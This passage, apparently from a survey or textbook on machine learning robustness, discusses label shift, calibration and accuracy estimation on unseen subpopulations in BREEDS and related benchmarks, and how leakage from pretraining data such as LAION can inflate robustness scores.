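For Living-17, the effect of $\alpha$ is easiest to see in the chance that two random test pictures have the same label. Under this formula, the chance is on average $(1+\alpha/17)/(1+\alpha)$:

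| $\alpha$ | Unchanged | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the same label | 6% | 14% | 29% | 53% | 69% |

At the most severe level, one or two animals make up most of the test set. The whole benchmark, which also covers text and tabular data, has 56 source-target pairs. Two draws for each pair at each of the five levels bring the total to 560, of which BREEDS accounts for 160.

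For a fixed classifier, changing the label proportions only changes the weight of each superclass in the overall score. Dirichlet draws average out to the original proportions, so this shift does not lower the classifier's score on average. But if accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points between superclasses, a single draw at $\alpha=0.5$ typically moves the overall score by about 16 points. Two draws are too few to average out this variation, so comparisons between methods should use the same draws.

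The layer does harm methods that adapt to unlabelled target pictures, which is what *RLSbench* was built to test. Some of these methods make source and target features more similar, which can fail if half the source pictures show dogs and hardly any target pictures do. On the image datasets, most adaptation methods helped or did little harm when class proportions changed slightly, but at $\alpha=0.5$ all except Noisy Student did worse than a classifier trained only on the source.

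Garg and colleagues add two corrections. During training, the method samples target pictures so that each label appears equally often according to the model's current guesses. Afterwards, it estimates the true target proportions $\hat p_t$ and uses them to adjust the model's score $f_j$ for each label:

$$f'_j=\frac{\hat p_t(j)\,f_j}{\sum_k\hat p_t(k)\,f_k}.$$

The estimate relies on error rates from the source, so unseen subclasses can make it wrong. Suppose a model calls 80% of source dogs and 10% of source cats "dog". In the target, half the pictures show dogs, but of breeds absent from the source, and the model recognizes only half of them. It then calls $0.5\times50\%+0.5\times10\%=30\%$ of the target pictures "dog". Solving $0.8q+0.1(1-q)=0.3$ with the source error rates gives $q=29\%$ dogs instead of 50%. The correction would lower the scores for "dog" and make the model miss even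 more of them.

On BREEDS, the benefit outweighed this danger on average. Adjusting the source-only classifier's scores raised its accuracy by 0.3 to 0.8 points, depending on the task. The results below are averages over all four test sets and all five levels of label shift, for a ResNet-18 without pretraining. FixMatch is an adaptation method that labels target pictures with the model's confident predictions and trains on altered copies of those pictures. SENTRY is another adaptation method, designed for changed label proportions.

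| Task | Source only, no augmentation (%) | Source only, augmentation (%) | FixMatch (%) | FixMatch with both corrections (%) | SENTRY (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 76.9 | 80.1 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 73.6 |
| Entity-30 | 62.6 | 69.8 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 58.5 |
| Living-17 | 64.1 | 69.3 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 53.4 |
| Non-living-26 | 54.8 | 64.0 | 63.0 | 64.8 | 44.8 |

These figures are higher than the usual BREEDS target scores because half the test sets contain familiar subclasses. Each figure also combines all the cells, so it can't show whether unseen subclasses and the new image source interact.

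Augmentation alone gained 3 to 9 points. Adding FixMatch with both corrections gained only another 1 to 3 points, even though FixMatch also trained on unlabelled images of the target subclasses. Simple augmentation also performed strongly on the controlled datasets of Jeon and colleagues.

SENTRY scored 6 to 19 points below the augmented source-only classifier on every BREEDS task. Its training was often unstable without ImageNet-pretrained weights, which a BREEDS test can't use.

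## Whether confidence warns of failure on unseen subpopulations

FixMatch works only if most of a model's confident predictions are right. An operator relies on the same assumption when accepting a classifier's confident answers and sending the doubtful ones to a person. This assumption is often unsafe on unseen subclasses, because accuracy falls sharply and confidence falls much less.

### Measuring calibration

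A classifier gives each superclass a probability, and its confidence in a picture is the largest of these. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the pictures where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_b$ by confidence, then compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

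$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_b)-\mathrm{conf}(B_b)\big|.$$

Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 95% confidence and gets 51 right (85%). It makes another 40 at 70% confidence and gets 26 right (65%). Its ECE is $0.6\times10+0.4\times5=8$ points.

Su and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width and compare familiar subclasses (the source, $s$) with unseen ones (the target, $t$) through three gaps:

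$$\Delta_{\text{acc}}=\mathrm{acc}_s-\mathrm{acc}_t,\qquad \Delta_{\text{conf}}=\mathrm{conf}_s-\mathrm{conf}_t,\qquad \Delta_{\text{cal}}=\mathrm{ECE}_t-\mathrm{ECE}_s.$$

When a model is overconfident at almost every confidence level, its expected calibration error (ECE) is close to its average confidence minus its accuracy. This held for all their networks, so $\Delta_{\text{cal}}\approx\Delta_{\text{acc}}-\Delta_{\text{conf}}$. The calibration gap is therefore roughly how much further accuracy fell than average confidence.

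### How far confidence falls

The experiments cover CIFAR-100, the 25-type ImageNet test, Living-17, Non-living-26 and iNaturalist. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, except on CIFAR-100, where it shows a ResNet-18. Each cell gives the figure for familiar subclasses, then for unseen ones.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
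| CIFAR-100 | 84.7 → 44.8 | 90.9 → 78.5 | 6.2 → 33.8 |
| 25-type ImageNet | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| Living-17 | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| Non-living-26 | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 4.4 → 26.5 |
| iNaturalist | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 10.3 → 19.3 |

The other architectures behaved similarly. Across all of them (two on CIFAR-100, five on the other datasets), accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on the first four datasets, while confidence fell by only 7 to 16. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 had the highest ECE on unseen subclasses in every dataset where Su and colleagues tested it. On Non-living-26, its accuracy on these subclasses was 30% and its average confidence was 76%. But it was already badly overconfident on that dataset's familiar subclasses, and its calibration gap was slightly smaller than ConvNeXt-T's.

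On iNaturalist, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points and confidence by 2 to 4. The ResNet-50 lost 0.29 points of confidence for each point of accuracy it lost, about the same as on Living-17 (0.27). The gap between the two drops was smaller on iNaturalist because accuracy fell less, not because confidence was more responsive.

ECE can depend on where the bins lie, especially when predictions cluster together. On the 25-type ImageNet test, half of the predictions on unseen subclasses fell in the top bin, above 93% confidence. The choice of bins doesn't explain the result, though, because switching to bins with equal numbers of predictions changed the calibration gaps by at most 0.7 points, and two measures that need no bins also got worse on unseen subclasses for every network.

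Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A standard measure of this is the AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the ResNet-50 on Living-17, the AUROC fell from 0.93 on familiar subclasses to 0.75 on unseen ones.

This matters to an operator who lets the model answer only when its confidence is high. One way to measure the risk is to rank the pictures from most to least confident, compute the error rate after adding each picture, and average those rates. On Living-17, this average rises from 1.4% for familiar subclasses to 24.8% for unseen ones. Much of the increase comes from the model making more errors overall, and the rest from confidence being less able to separate errors from correct answers.

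### The same loss of accuracy from corruption

Networks are often overconfident on changed data, so any change that lowered accuracy by 30 points might have produced the figures above. Su and colleagues checked this with corruptions chosen to lower the ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the unseen subclasses did. If confidence depended only on accuracy, it would have fallen equally in both cases.

| Dataset | Confidence lost to unseen subclasses (points) | Confidence lost to corruption (points) | Corruptions used |
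|---|---|---|---|
| 25-type ImageNet | 10.8 | 18.6 | 14 |
| Living-17 | 8.9 | 19.0 | 11 |
| Non-living-26 | 16.2 | 23.1 | 11 |
| iNaturalist | 3.8 | 8.3 | 3 |
| Average | 9.9 | 17.3 | |

Corruption lowered confidence more on every dataset. The comparison rules out accuracy loss by itself as the explanation.

However, the model still isn't well calibrated under corruption. On Living-17, a corruption that lowers accuracy by 32 points lowers confidence by only 19, so overconfidence grows by about 13 points, compared with about 23 for unseen subclasses. The test covers only one architecture, and the iNaturalist figure averages only three corruptions. The averages don't show whether some individual corruptions left confidence as high as the unseen subclasses did.

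The test also does not show that the model generally fails to notice unfamiliar animals. Noise makes a picture look less like every class, while an unseen subclass may closely resemble the wrong class. A model that confidently calls a Great Pyrenees a fox because the dog has white fur is responding to a real resemblance, which grain or blur would rarely create.

### Why unseen subclasses don't look new

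Su and colleagues propose that the broad training labels cause the problem. A network trained only to label images "dog" doesn't need to distinguish bloodhounds from Pekinese, so its features for them merge. The features of an unseen breed then fall among those of familiar breeds, so the breed doesn't look new.

One test of whether unseen subclasses look new to a model used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a picture's features are from the centre of the nearest training class, allowing for how spread out the features are. If unseen subclasses looked new, their pictures would be further away. On Living-17, a random picture from an unseen subclass was further away than a random picture from a familiar one only 46% of the time, slightly less often than by chance, and the other datasets gave similar figures.

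Another of their experiments suggests that merged features are not the main cause of the overconfidence. Two-stage training, in which the network first learns to tell the source subclasses apart, should keep their features separate, but the ResNet-50's calibration gap on Living-17 fell only from 23.1 to 22.7 points. The largest improvement across the 12 comparisons was 5.4 points. Two subclasses per superclass may be too few to teach a network much about how breeds differ, so the explanation could still hold with more subclasses.

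The number of training subclasses seems to matter. In the 25-type ImageNet test, overconfidence on unseen subclasses tended to be higher for types with fewer training subclasses, with a rank correlation of −0.82. The ECE on unseen subclasses was 2.2 points for dogs, which had 117 training subclasses, and 80.6 for big cats, which had three. The relationship is loose in the middle of the range, where fish and vegetables both had 11 training subclasses but had ECEs of 7.0 and 27.5 on unseen ones.

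The controlled test with one to four training subclasses per type supports the same conclusion. With the number of pictures fixed, the calibration gap shrank from 30.6 points with one subclass to 28.9 with two, 23.8 with three and 22.6 with four.

The network's average confidence on unseen subclasses, estimated roughly by adding ECE to accuracy, rose from about 59% to 72% as the number of training subclasses increased from one to four. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank because accuracy rose faster, by about 20 points. Nobody has tested more than four subclasses this way.

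Pretraining helped more. With a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on all 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes, the calibration gap on the 25-type test fell from 19.2 to 12.8 points. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount as before, but confidence fell by 14.5 points instead of 11.2. This is a fair test of unseen subclasses because the held-out kinds are not among those 1,000 classes.

Pretraining also nearly eliminated the difference between unseen subclasses and corruption. For each point of accuracy lost, the pretrained network lost 0.52 points of confidence on unseen subclasses and 0.56 under corruption, compared with 0.37 and 0.76 for the network trained from scratch. (The matched test implies about 0.61 instead of 0.76, so the two experiments evidently averaged the corruptions differently.) The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance also rose, from chance level to 0.75. The weak response to new subclasses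 may therefore be partly due to small training sets with broad labels, and less typical of image classifiers in general.

### Recalibrating the model

Temperature scaling is the standard correction for overconfidence. It divides the network's superclass scores $z$ by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities, $\hat p=\operatorname{softmax}(z/T)$. A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even, which lowers confidence without changing the predicted superclass. Vector scaling is more flexible because it adjusts each superclass's score separately.

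Su and colleagues fitted both on held-out pictures of familiar subclasses, then applied them to pictures of unseen subclasses. The table gives the ResNet-50's ECE on the unseen subclasses, in points.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25-type ImageNet | 21.7 | 17.8 | 16.6 |
| Living-17 | 27.6 | 19.6 | 25.3 |
| Non-living-26 | 26.5 | 18.7 | 25.0 |
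| iNaturalist | 19.3 | 8.3 | 12.5 |

Temperature scaling worked well on the familiar subclasses used to fit it, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.4 to 2.2 points. On unseen subclasses, it removed little of the calibration error except on iNaturalist. Vector scaling did worse on three of the four datasets, probably because its extra parameters overfitted the familiar subclasses.

To see whether any temperature could work, they also fitted one using the labels of pictures from unseen subclasses. The best value was 2 to 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for familiar subclasses, and it cut the ECE on unseen subclasses to between 2 and 5 points. But it made the model underconfident on familiar subclasses, raising their ECE to about 10 points. An operator would therefore have to apply it only to pictures from unseen subclasses, but wouldn't know which pictures those were.

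Su and colleagues add that temperature scaling can't improve the ranking of right and wrong answers because it preserves the order of the confidences. That is strictly true only with two labels. With more, temperature scaling can change the order, as Garg and colleagues note in their 2022 paper on predicting accuracy without labels, because a picture's confidence depends on the scores of all the labels. There is still no reason to expect it to improve the ranking much.

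The paper describes calibration on unseen subclasses as unexplored, but a year earlier Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, had already studied it on Living-17 and Entity-30, along with six other datasets. They tested more remedies, and some worked better:

- Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than 100% for the right label, and entropy regularization penalizes predictions that put nearly all the probability on one label. Together they cut the ECE on unseen subclasses by about half on both BREEDS tasks, compared with ordinary training.
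- Adding photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the data used to fit the temperature improved calibration under shift on all eight datasets. About one texture picture for every ten ordinary ones was enough.
- Averaging the predictions of three networks also helped. It worked best when each network had its own temperature fitted beforehand, without the textures.

These gains often came with worse calibration on the source, particularly with the textures. Pictures that belong to none of the classes probably raise the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence on all inputs. An operator who expects many unseen subclasses might accept this, but if few are expected, it would mainly lower confidence in answers that were mostly right.

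Roschewitz and colleagues got their best results overall by fine-tuning large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2. Like CLIP's accuracy on Living-17, these results are weak evidence about kinds of animal that are new to the model.

### Detecting which pictures are new

If a system could recognize pictures of unseen subclasses, it could apply a higher temperature to them or pass them to a person. Besides the Mahalanobis distance, Su and colleagues tried two simple scores, low confidence and the energy score. The energy score, $-\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$, combines the network's scores $z_j$ for all the labels and is higher when they are all low.

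On Living-17, the network was less confident on a picture from an unseen subpopulation than on one from a familiar subpopulation 72% of the time, and the energy score distinguished the two 70% of the time. The figures were similar on the other ImageNet-based datasets, but only 56% on iNaturalist. The scores reflect more than mistakes, since low confidence still identified the unseen picture 70% of the time on Living-17 when only correctly classified pictures were counted.

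Low confidence is too weak a warning of unseen subclasses to be of much use. On the ImageNet-based datasets, a confidence threshold that flagged 5% of familiar pictures flagged 12% to 16% of pictures from unseen subclasses. If 100 of every 1,000 pictures showed unseen subclasses, the system would flag 45 familiar pictures and about 14 unseen ones. Three quarters of its alarms would be false, and it would miss about 86 unseen pictures.

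### Predicting accuracy without labels

Even if no score can pick out the individual errors, an operator might estimate how many there are. The difference of confidences (DoC) assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_t=\mathrm{acc}_s-(\mathrm{conf}_s-\mathrm{conf}_t).$$

For the ResNet-50 on Living-17, source accuracy is 89.2% and confidence falls by 8.9 points, so DoC predicts an accuracy of 80.3% on unseen subclasses. The true figure is 56.8%. The error, 23.5 points, is $\Delta_{\text{acc}}-\Delta_{\text{conf}}$ by definition, so DoC fails by almost exactly the size of the calibration gap. For an average corruption that lowers accuracy equally, it would predict about 70%. (The formula printed in Garg and colleagues' paper starts from source error instead of source accuracy, which would make the predicted error fall when confidence falls.)

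Their own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), doesn't require confidence and accuracy to fall by the same amount:

1. Choose a score that is higher when the model is surer. It can be the confidence itself or the negative entropy, which also takes account of how the remaining probability is spread.
2. Take held-out source pictures with labels and measure the model's error rate on them.
3. Find the threshold at which the share of these pictures scoring below it equals the error rate.
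4. Apply the same threshold to the unlabelled target pictures. The share that scores below it is the predicted error rate.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 source pictures wrong. ATC then sets its threshold at the score with exactly 100 source pictures below it, say 0.62. If 280 of 1,000 target pictures score below 0.62, ATC predicts an accuracy of 72%. This estimate is correct as long as the number of correctly classified target pictures below the threshold equals the number of misclassified ones above it. Unseen subclasses add confident errors above the threshold, so ATC should overestimate accuracy.

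Garg and colleagues tested both methods on BREEDS with a temperature-scaled DenseNet-121. The table gives the average absolute error, in percentage points, of the accuracy predicted by ATC with negative entropy.

| Task | DoC, familiar subclasses | DoC, unseen | ATC, familiar subclasses | ATC, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 10.5 | 21.2 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Entity-30 | 13.5 | 25.4 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
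| Living-17 | 10.1 | 25.7 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| Non-living-26 | 15.6 | 29.3 | 10.3 | 18.3 |

Each figure averages over 99 test sets, of which 95 are corrupted, so the "unseen" columns measure the combined effect of corruption and new subclasses. New subclasses roughly doubled DoC's error. ATC had lower error throughout, but an estimate that is off by 11 or 18 points on average is a poor basis for deciding whether to use a model.

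They also tried to correct DoC by fitting a line between its predictions and the true accuracies on corrupted pictures of familiar subclasses. The correction cut DoC's error on unseen Living-17 subclasses from 24.3 to 13.7 points, but ATC's error was 10.1 points without any correction. On Non-living-26, the corrected DoC was slightly better than ATC. The correction can't work fully because the line is fitted to how much confidence falls when corruption lowers accuracy, and confidence falls less when unseen subclasses lower it. Su and colleagues later measured that difference directly in their matched test.

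The newest method in this line, from *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compares the tested network's predictions with those of a second model, CLIP. It first finds the temperature that makes CLIP's predictions as similar as possible to the network's. It then averages the two models' predictions, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about a picture, and scores each picture by how well the network agrees with the average. Finally, it applies a threshold fitted on source data, as ATC does.

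On unseen BREEDS subclasses, the CLIP-based method's average error in estimating accuracy was between 5.4 and 6.7 points, compared with 7.3 to 9.3 for ATC and about 20 to 22 for DoC. On familiar subclasses, it did worse than ATC on all four tasks. CLIP helps most where it has knowledge that the tested network lacks, so the method might help much less with a newly described species or a confidential product.

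COTT did about as well on unseen subclasses, with errors of 5.8 to 7.8 points, without using a second model. It compares the network's predicted labels with the label proportions in the source data, which suits BREEDS because the target data has the same proportions.

### Estimates under spurious correlation

When a spurious correlation breaks, a model can be confidently wrong because a misleading feature is present. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC still works in a simple linear model where one feature determines the label and another usually agrees with it. Every error and every example below ATC's confidence threshold there comes from the group in which the two features disagree. If that group becomes more common in the target, the number of examples below the threshold grows at the same rate as the number of errors.

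*ODP-Bench* tests ten methods for estimating accuracy on 29 datasets. It ranks a set of trained models by the accuracy each method predicts, then compares that ranking with their ranking by true accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Dataset | ATC | DoC | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
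| ImageNet-C | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 | 0.83 | −0.88 |
| CelebA | 0.39 | 0.37 | −0.83 |
| CheXpert | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.85 |

The last three datasets test models on a subgroup that breaks a correlation in the training data, such as blond men in CelebA, where most blond people are women. Networks tend to label these men "not blond" with high confidence. COTT ranked the models in almost reverse order. These datasets badly violate its assumption about label proportions, because all the examples in each target set have the same label.

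That single label could have caused the other failures too, so the benchmark also tested one category at a time in PACS, which has no strong spurious correlation. ATC's rank correlation stayed between 0.74 and 0.88 there. This makes spurious correlation the likelier cause on the other datasets, though PACS differs from them in other ways.

The individual figures are rough because each of the last three datasets has only 30 models, and chance alone could easily produce a correlation of 0.3 in either direction. CelebA's target also has only 180 pictures. The benchmark measures ranking, so a method that overestimated every model by 20 points could still score 1. The benchmark doesn't include BREEDS.

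### Prediction sets when the mixture changes

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one label and a confidence. The user chooses an error rate $\alpha$, and the set contains the right label with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. The simplest version scores each label by one minus its predicted probability. It then sets a threshold so that about $1-\alpha$ of the true labels in a set of calibration images score below it, with a small correction for sample size. For a new image, it returns every label that scores below the threshold. Less confident predictions therefore give larger sets.

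The guarantee requires the calibration and test pictures to come from the same distribution. Suppose a threshold covers the right label for 98% of easy pictures and 82% of hard ones. With equal numbers of each, coverage is 90%. If 90% of the test pictures are hard, coverage falls to $0.1\times98+0.9\times82=83.6\%$.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* corrects for this by training a second classifier to estimate which group each test picture belongs to. Let $\hat\lambda_k$ be the estimated share of group $k$. Among the $n_k$ calibration pictures from that group, let $m_k(q)$ be the number whose true label scores at most $q$. The method then uses the smallest threshold $q$ for which

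$$\sum_k\hat\lambda_k\,\frac{m_k(q)}{n_k+1}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

If the test set contains mostly hard pictures, the hard group gets more weight and the threshold rises. One version estimates the group shares separately for each picture, and another averages them over the whole unlabelled test set. The second version's guarantee holds with a less accurate group classifier, because errors on individual pictures can cancel out.

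The main experiment used 100 random mixtures of 26 groups of ImageNet classes, with a target of 95% coverage. Both versions reached the target on every mixture, while the ordinary method fell short on some. Setting the threshold for the hardest group also kept coverage above 95%, but made the prediction sets much larger than necessary. A third version, which doesn't need group labels, gives more weight to calibration pictures that resemble the test picture. It reached the target on most mixtures but not all.

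All three need calibration pictures from every group in the test. Only the mixture is then unknown, and the pictures themselves carry information about it. An absent group has no calibration pictures, so $m_k$ and $n_k$ are both zero and nothing shows how high the threshold should be. The group classifier must assign a polar bear to some group it knows, perhaps the training bears, on which the model does well. The correction could then lower the threshold when the threshold should rise. Su and colleagues likewise point out that recalibration by reweighting needs calibration pictures similar to the test picture, and that an unseen subclass has almost none.

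The possible loss of coverage grows with the share of test pictures from absent groups. If that share is a fifth and the threshold gives 95% coverage on the rest, overall coverage could be as low as $0.8\times95\%=76\%$. In a strict BREEDS test, every target picture comes from an absent group, so the method guarantees no coverage.

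## Checking that the model has not already seen the shift

Polar bears are an absent group only if the model never trained on them. The source data in Living-17 contains none, but the model's pretraining data may have included them. A model pretrained on all of ImageNet has already trained on about 1,300 pictures labelled "polar bear", and one pretrained on web pictures has probably trained on far more. Noise can leak into training in the same way, and researchers can leak information about the target data by choosing whichever model does best on it.

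In a combined test, each shift needs its own check. For example, a network trained from scratch on the Living-17 source data, with noise added to the training images, has already seen noise but has not seen polar bears, which appear only in the target data.

### Pretrained weights

Anyone who uses a pretrained model also uses its whole pretraining dataset, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for the influence of pretraining data in benchmarks whose test pictures come from a new source or style. They adapted a ResNet-50 pretrained with ImageNet's labels, either by retraining only the last layer, which relies mostly on the pretrained features, or by fine-tuning the whole network, which relies more on the benchmark's own training data.

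If the network learned to generalize from the benchmark's data, fine-tuning should score higher than training only the last layer. On OfficeHome, a set of household objects in four styles, it scored lower, averaging 65.5% against 67.9%. On the sketches in PACS, which look much less like ImageNet, fine-tuning scored 77.1% and last-layer training 45.9%. Fine-tuning also scored higher on OfficeHome, 57.3% against 43.4%, when the weights came from self-supervised pretraining, which uses ImageNet's pictures without their labels. So the scores depended heavily on how closely the test data resembled the labelled pretraining data, although resemblance is weaker evidence of leakage than a list of shared classes would be.

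Yu and colleagues recommend using self-supervised weights or training from scratch. For BREEDS, self-supervised weights from the full ImageNet aren't enough, because the network has still trained on the polar bear images, even though it didn't see their labels.

### Pictures from the web

CLIP does far better than ImageNet-trained networks on drawings of ImageNet classes. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, 2023) checked whether CLIP had seen those drawings in training by searching LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures used to train open versions of CLIP. LAION-400M contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings in the test set ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained near duplicates of 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the drawings with no close match in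 LAION-400M and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

That correlation could arise without any leakage, since clear drawings of common objects are both easier to classify and more likely to have close matches. The researchers therefore removed the close matches and retrained CLIP. Let $s(t,x)$ be the similarity of test picture $t$ and training picture $x$, measured with CLIP's own features. They removed every LAION picture $x$ for which

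$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\in\text{ImageNet}}s(t,z)$$

for some test picture $t$, so that no remaining picture was closer to a test drawing than ImageNet's closest one. This took out 8.3 million of 201 million pictures, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%.

But that rule can remove a sketch of a dog and leave sketches of other animals. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that drawings, paintings and other renditions still made up at least 6.4% of a similarly pruned collection. To try to remove the whole style, they labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and kept the 57 million pictures that were most clearly photographs. The table shows the accuracy of CLIP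 models trained from scratch on three collections of that size, averaged over several test sets.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random LAION pictures | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on them by more than half. On a separate sample, about 5% of the pictures the filter accepted as photographs were something else. At that rate, nearly 3 million of the 57 million would not be photographs, so the true dependence on renditions may be slightly larger than the table shows.

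The two results are compatible. CLIP can classify drawings well without having trained on close copies of the test drawings, but much of its accuracy depends on having trained on other drawings. Neither experiment ran the equivalent test for BREEDS, which would require removing every picture of a polar bear from the web data, not just copies of the test pictures.

### Corruptions on the web and LAION-C

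Web pictures also contain noise, blur, fog and compression artifacts. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures that looked like the test images. A web-trained model may therefore score high on ImageNet-C partly because it was trained on similar pictures.

Their replacement benchmark has six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

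- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from tiles, each a different picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short coloured strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches of other pictures.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

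Each has five levels, applied to 273 ImageNet validation pictures in each of 16 broad classes, for 131,040 images in total.

To check that the distortions were new, Li and colleagues computed the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of image features in two collections. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for LAION-C. They also cited models' lower accuracy on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence because they had set the strongest levels so that people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing. At the top level of Stickers, the patches hide 92% of the object, which would make the task hard even for a model familiar with stickers.

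The best network they tested, EVA-G, averaged 67.5%, against 47.0% for people and 19.9% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, though both are now old models. So the best web-trained networks did well on distortions that were probably absent from their training data. Their lead over people came mostly from the shapes, stickers and checkerboard, and Li and colleagues suspect that on heavily covered pictures the networks use whatever background remains visible.

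ImageNet-C is still somewhat useful for comparing such models. Across 40 of them, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.66, so about 83% of pairs of models rank in the same order on both, ignoring ties.

### Augmentations that resemble the test

Researchers usually leave the test corruptions out of training, but a different operation used in training can produce similar images. Mintun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on images overlaid with altered copies of themselves. None of the alterations was motion blur, but an image overlaid with sideways-shifted copies looks much like a motion-blurred one. Networks trained with geometric changes did far better on motion blur than ordinary networks, while training with colour changes brought no improvement.

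To measure the resemblance, they represent each operation by the average change $f$ it causes in a network's features. The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption $c$ is then

$$d=\min_{a\in\mathbb A}\lVert f(a)-\bar f(c)\rVert,$$

where $\mathbb A$ is a large sample of the changes the method can make and $\bar f(c)$ is the corruption's average effect. Across 512 combinations of simple augmentations, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. They use the minimum because a few similar examples are enough. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the training pictures was almost zero.

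ImageNet-C̄, their set of dissimilar corruptions, shows how much of a method's gain depended on resemblance. They matched its severities to ImageNet-C so that an ordinary network makes about the same number of errors on both. These are ResNet-50 results:

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C̄ (%) | Gain over ordinary training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
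| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 → 1.1 |
| Stylized | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 → 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 → 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 → 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training pictures, kept only an eighth of its gain. Stylized training kept a third. AugMix kept more than half, both alone and with DeepAugment, though the comparison in the last row is less exact because that network was trained with different settings. Robust models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent increase in error, so the new corruptions aren't simply harder.

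ImageNet-C comes with four extra corruptions for tuning, but Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the 15 test corruptions to show whether a method works on unfamiliar ones.

### Tuning on target results and reusing public test sets

Information about the target domain can leak into a model that never trained on target images if a researcher tries many settings and keeps the one that scores best on the target. Yu and colleagues compared this with choosing settings on held-out source images. On four groups of test domains from DomainNet and NICO++, choosing on the target raised the score by 0.07 to 1.26 points. When they chose one setting for three test domains, the advantage shrank by 35% to 79%. A researcher using BREEDS could likewise choose one setting for several random splits.

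Chance alone can produce gains of this size on Living-17. If 20 models were equally good, and for any two of them exactly one was right on 340 of the 1,700 target pictures, the best would score about 1.4 points above their average. Later papers reuse the same pictures and build on methods that did well before, so methods are still selected by their scores on those pictures even if each team tunes only on its own source data.

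All BREEDS test pictures come from ImageNet's public validation set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near duplicates of only 0.14% of that set in LAION-400M, so direct copies are a minor problem there. ImageNet's own training set contains near duplicates of 2.67% of the validation set. If the duplicates share a label with the test pictures they match, they raise the source score of a BREEDS model trained from scratch but not its target score. A model with 90% source accuracy could gain at most about 0.3 points, because it would have classified most of those test pictures correctly anyway.

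Networks can also learn a dataset's labelling habits. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 ImageNet validation pictures from 625 classes. Under the new labels, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, rose from 68.7% to 76.7%, while that of EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet, stayed at 90%. On the 1,894 pictures with a single new label that contradicted the old one, Qwen3-VL scored 37.9% and EVA-02 scored 26.8%. EVA-02 has probably learned some of ImageNet's mistakes. The annotators saw 20 model suggestions for each picture, which may have influenced the new labels.

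### Exposure as a way to make a model robust

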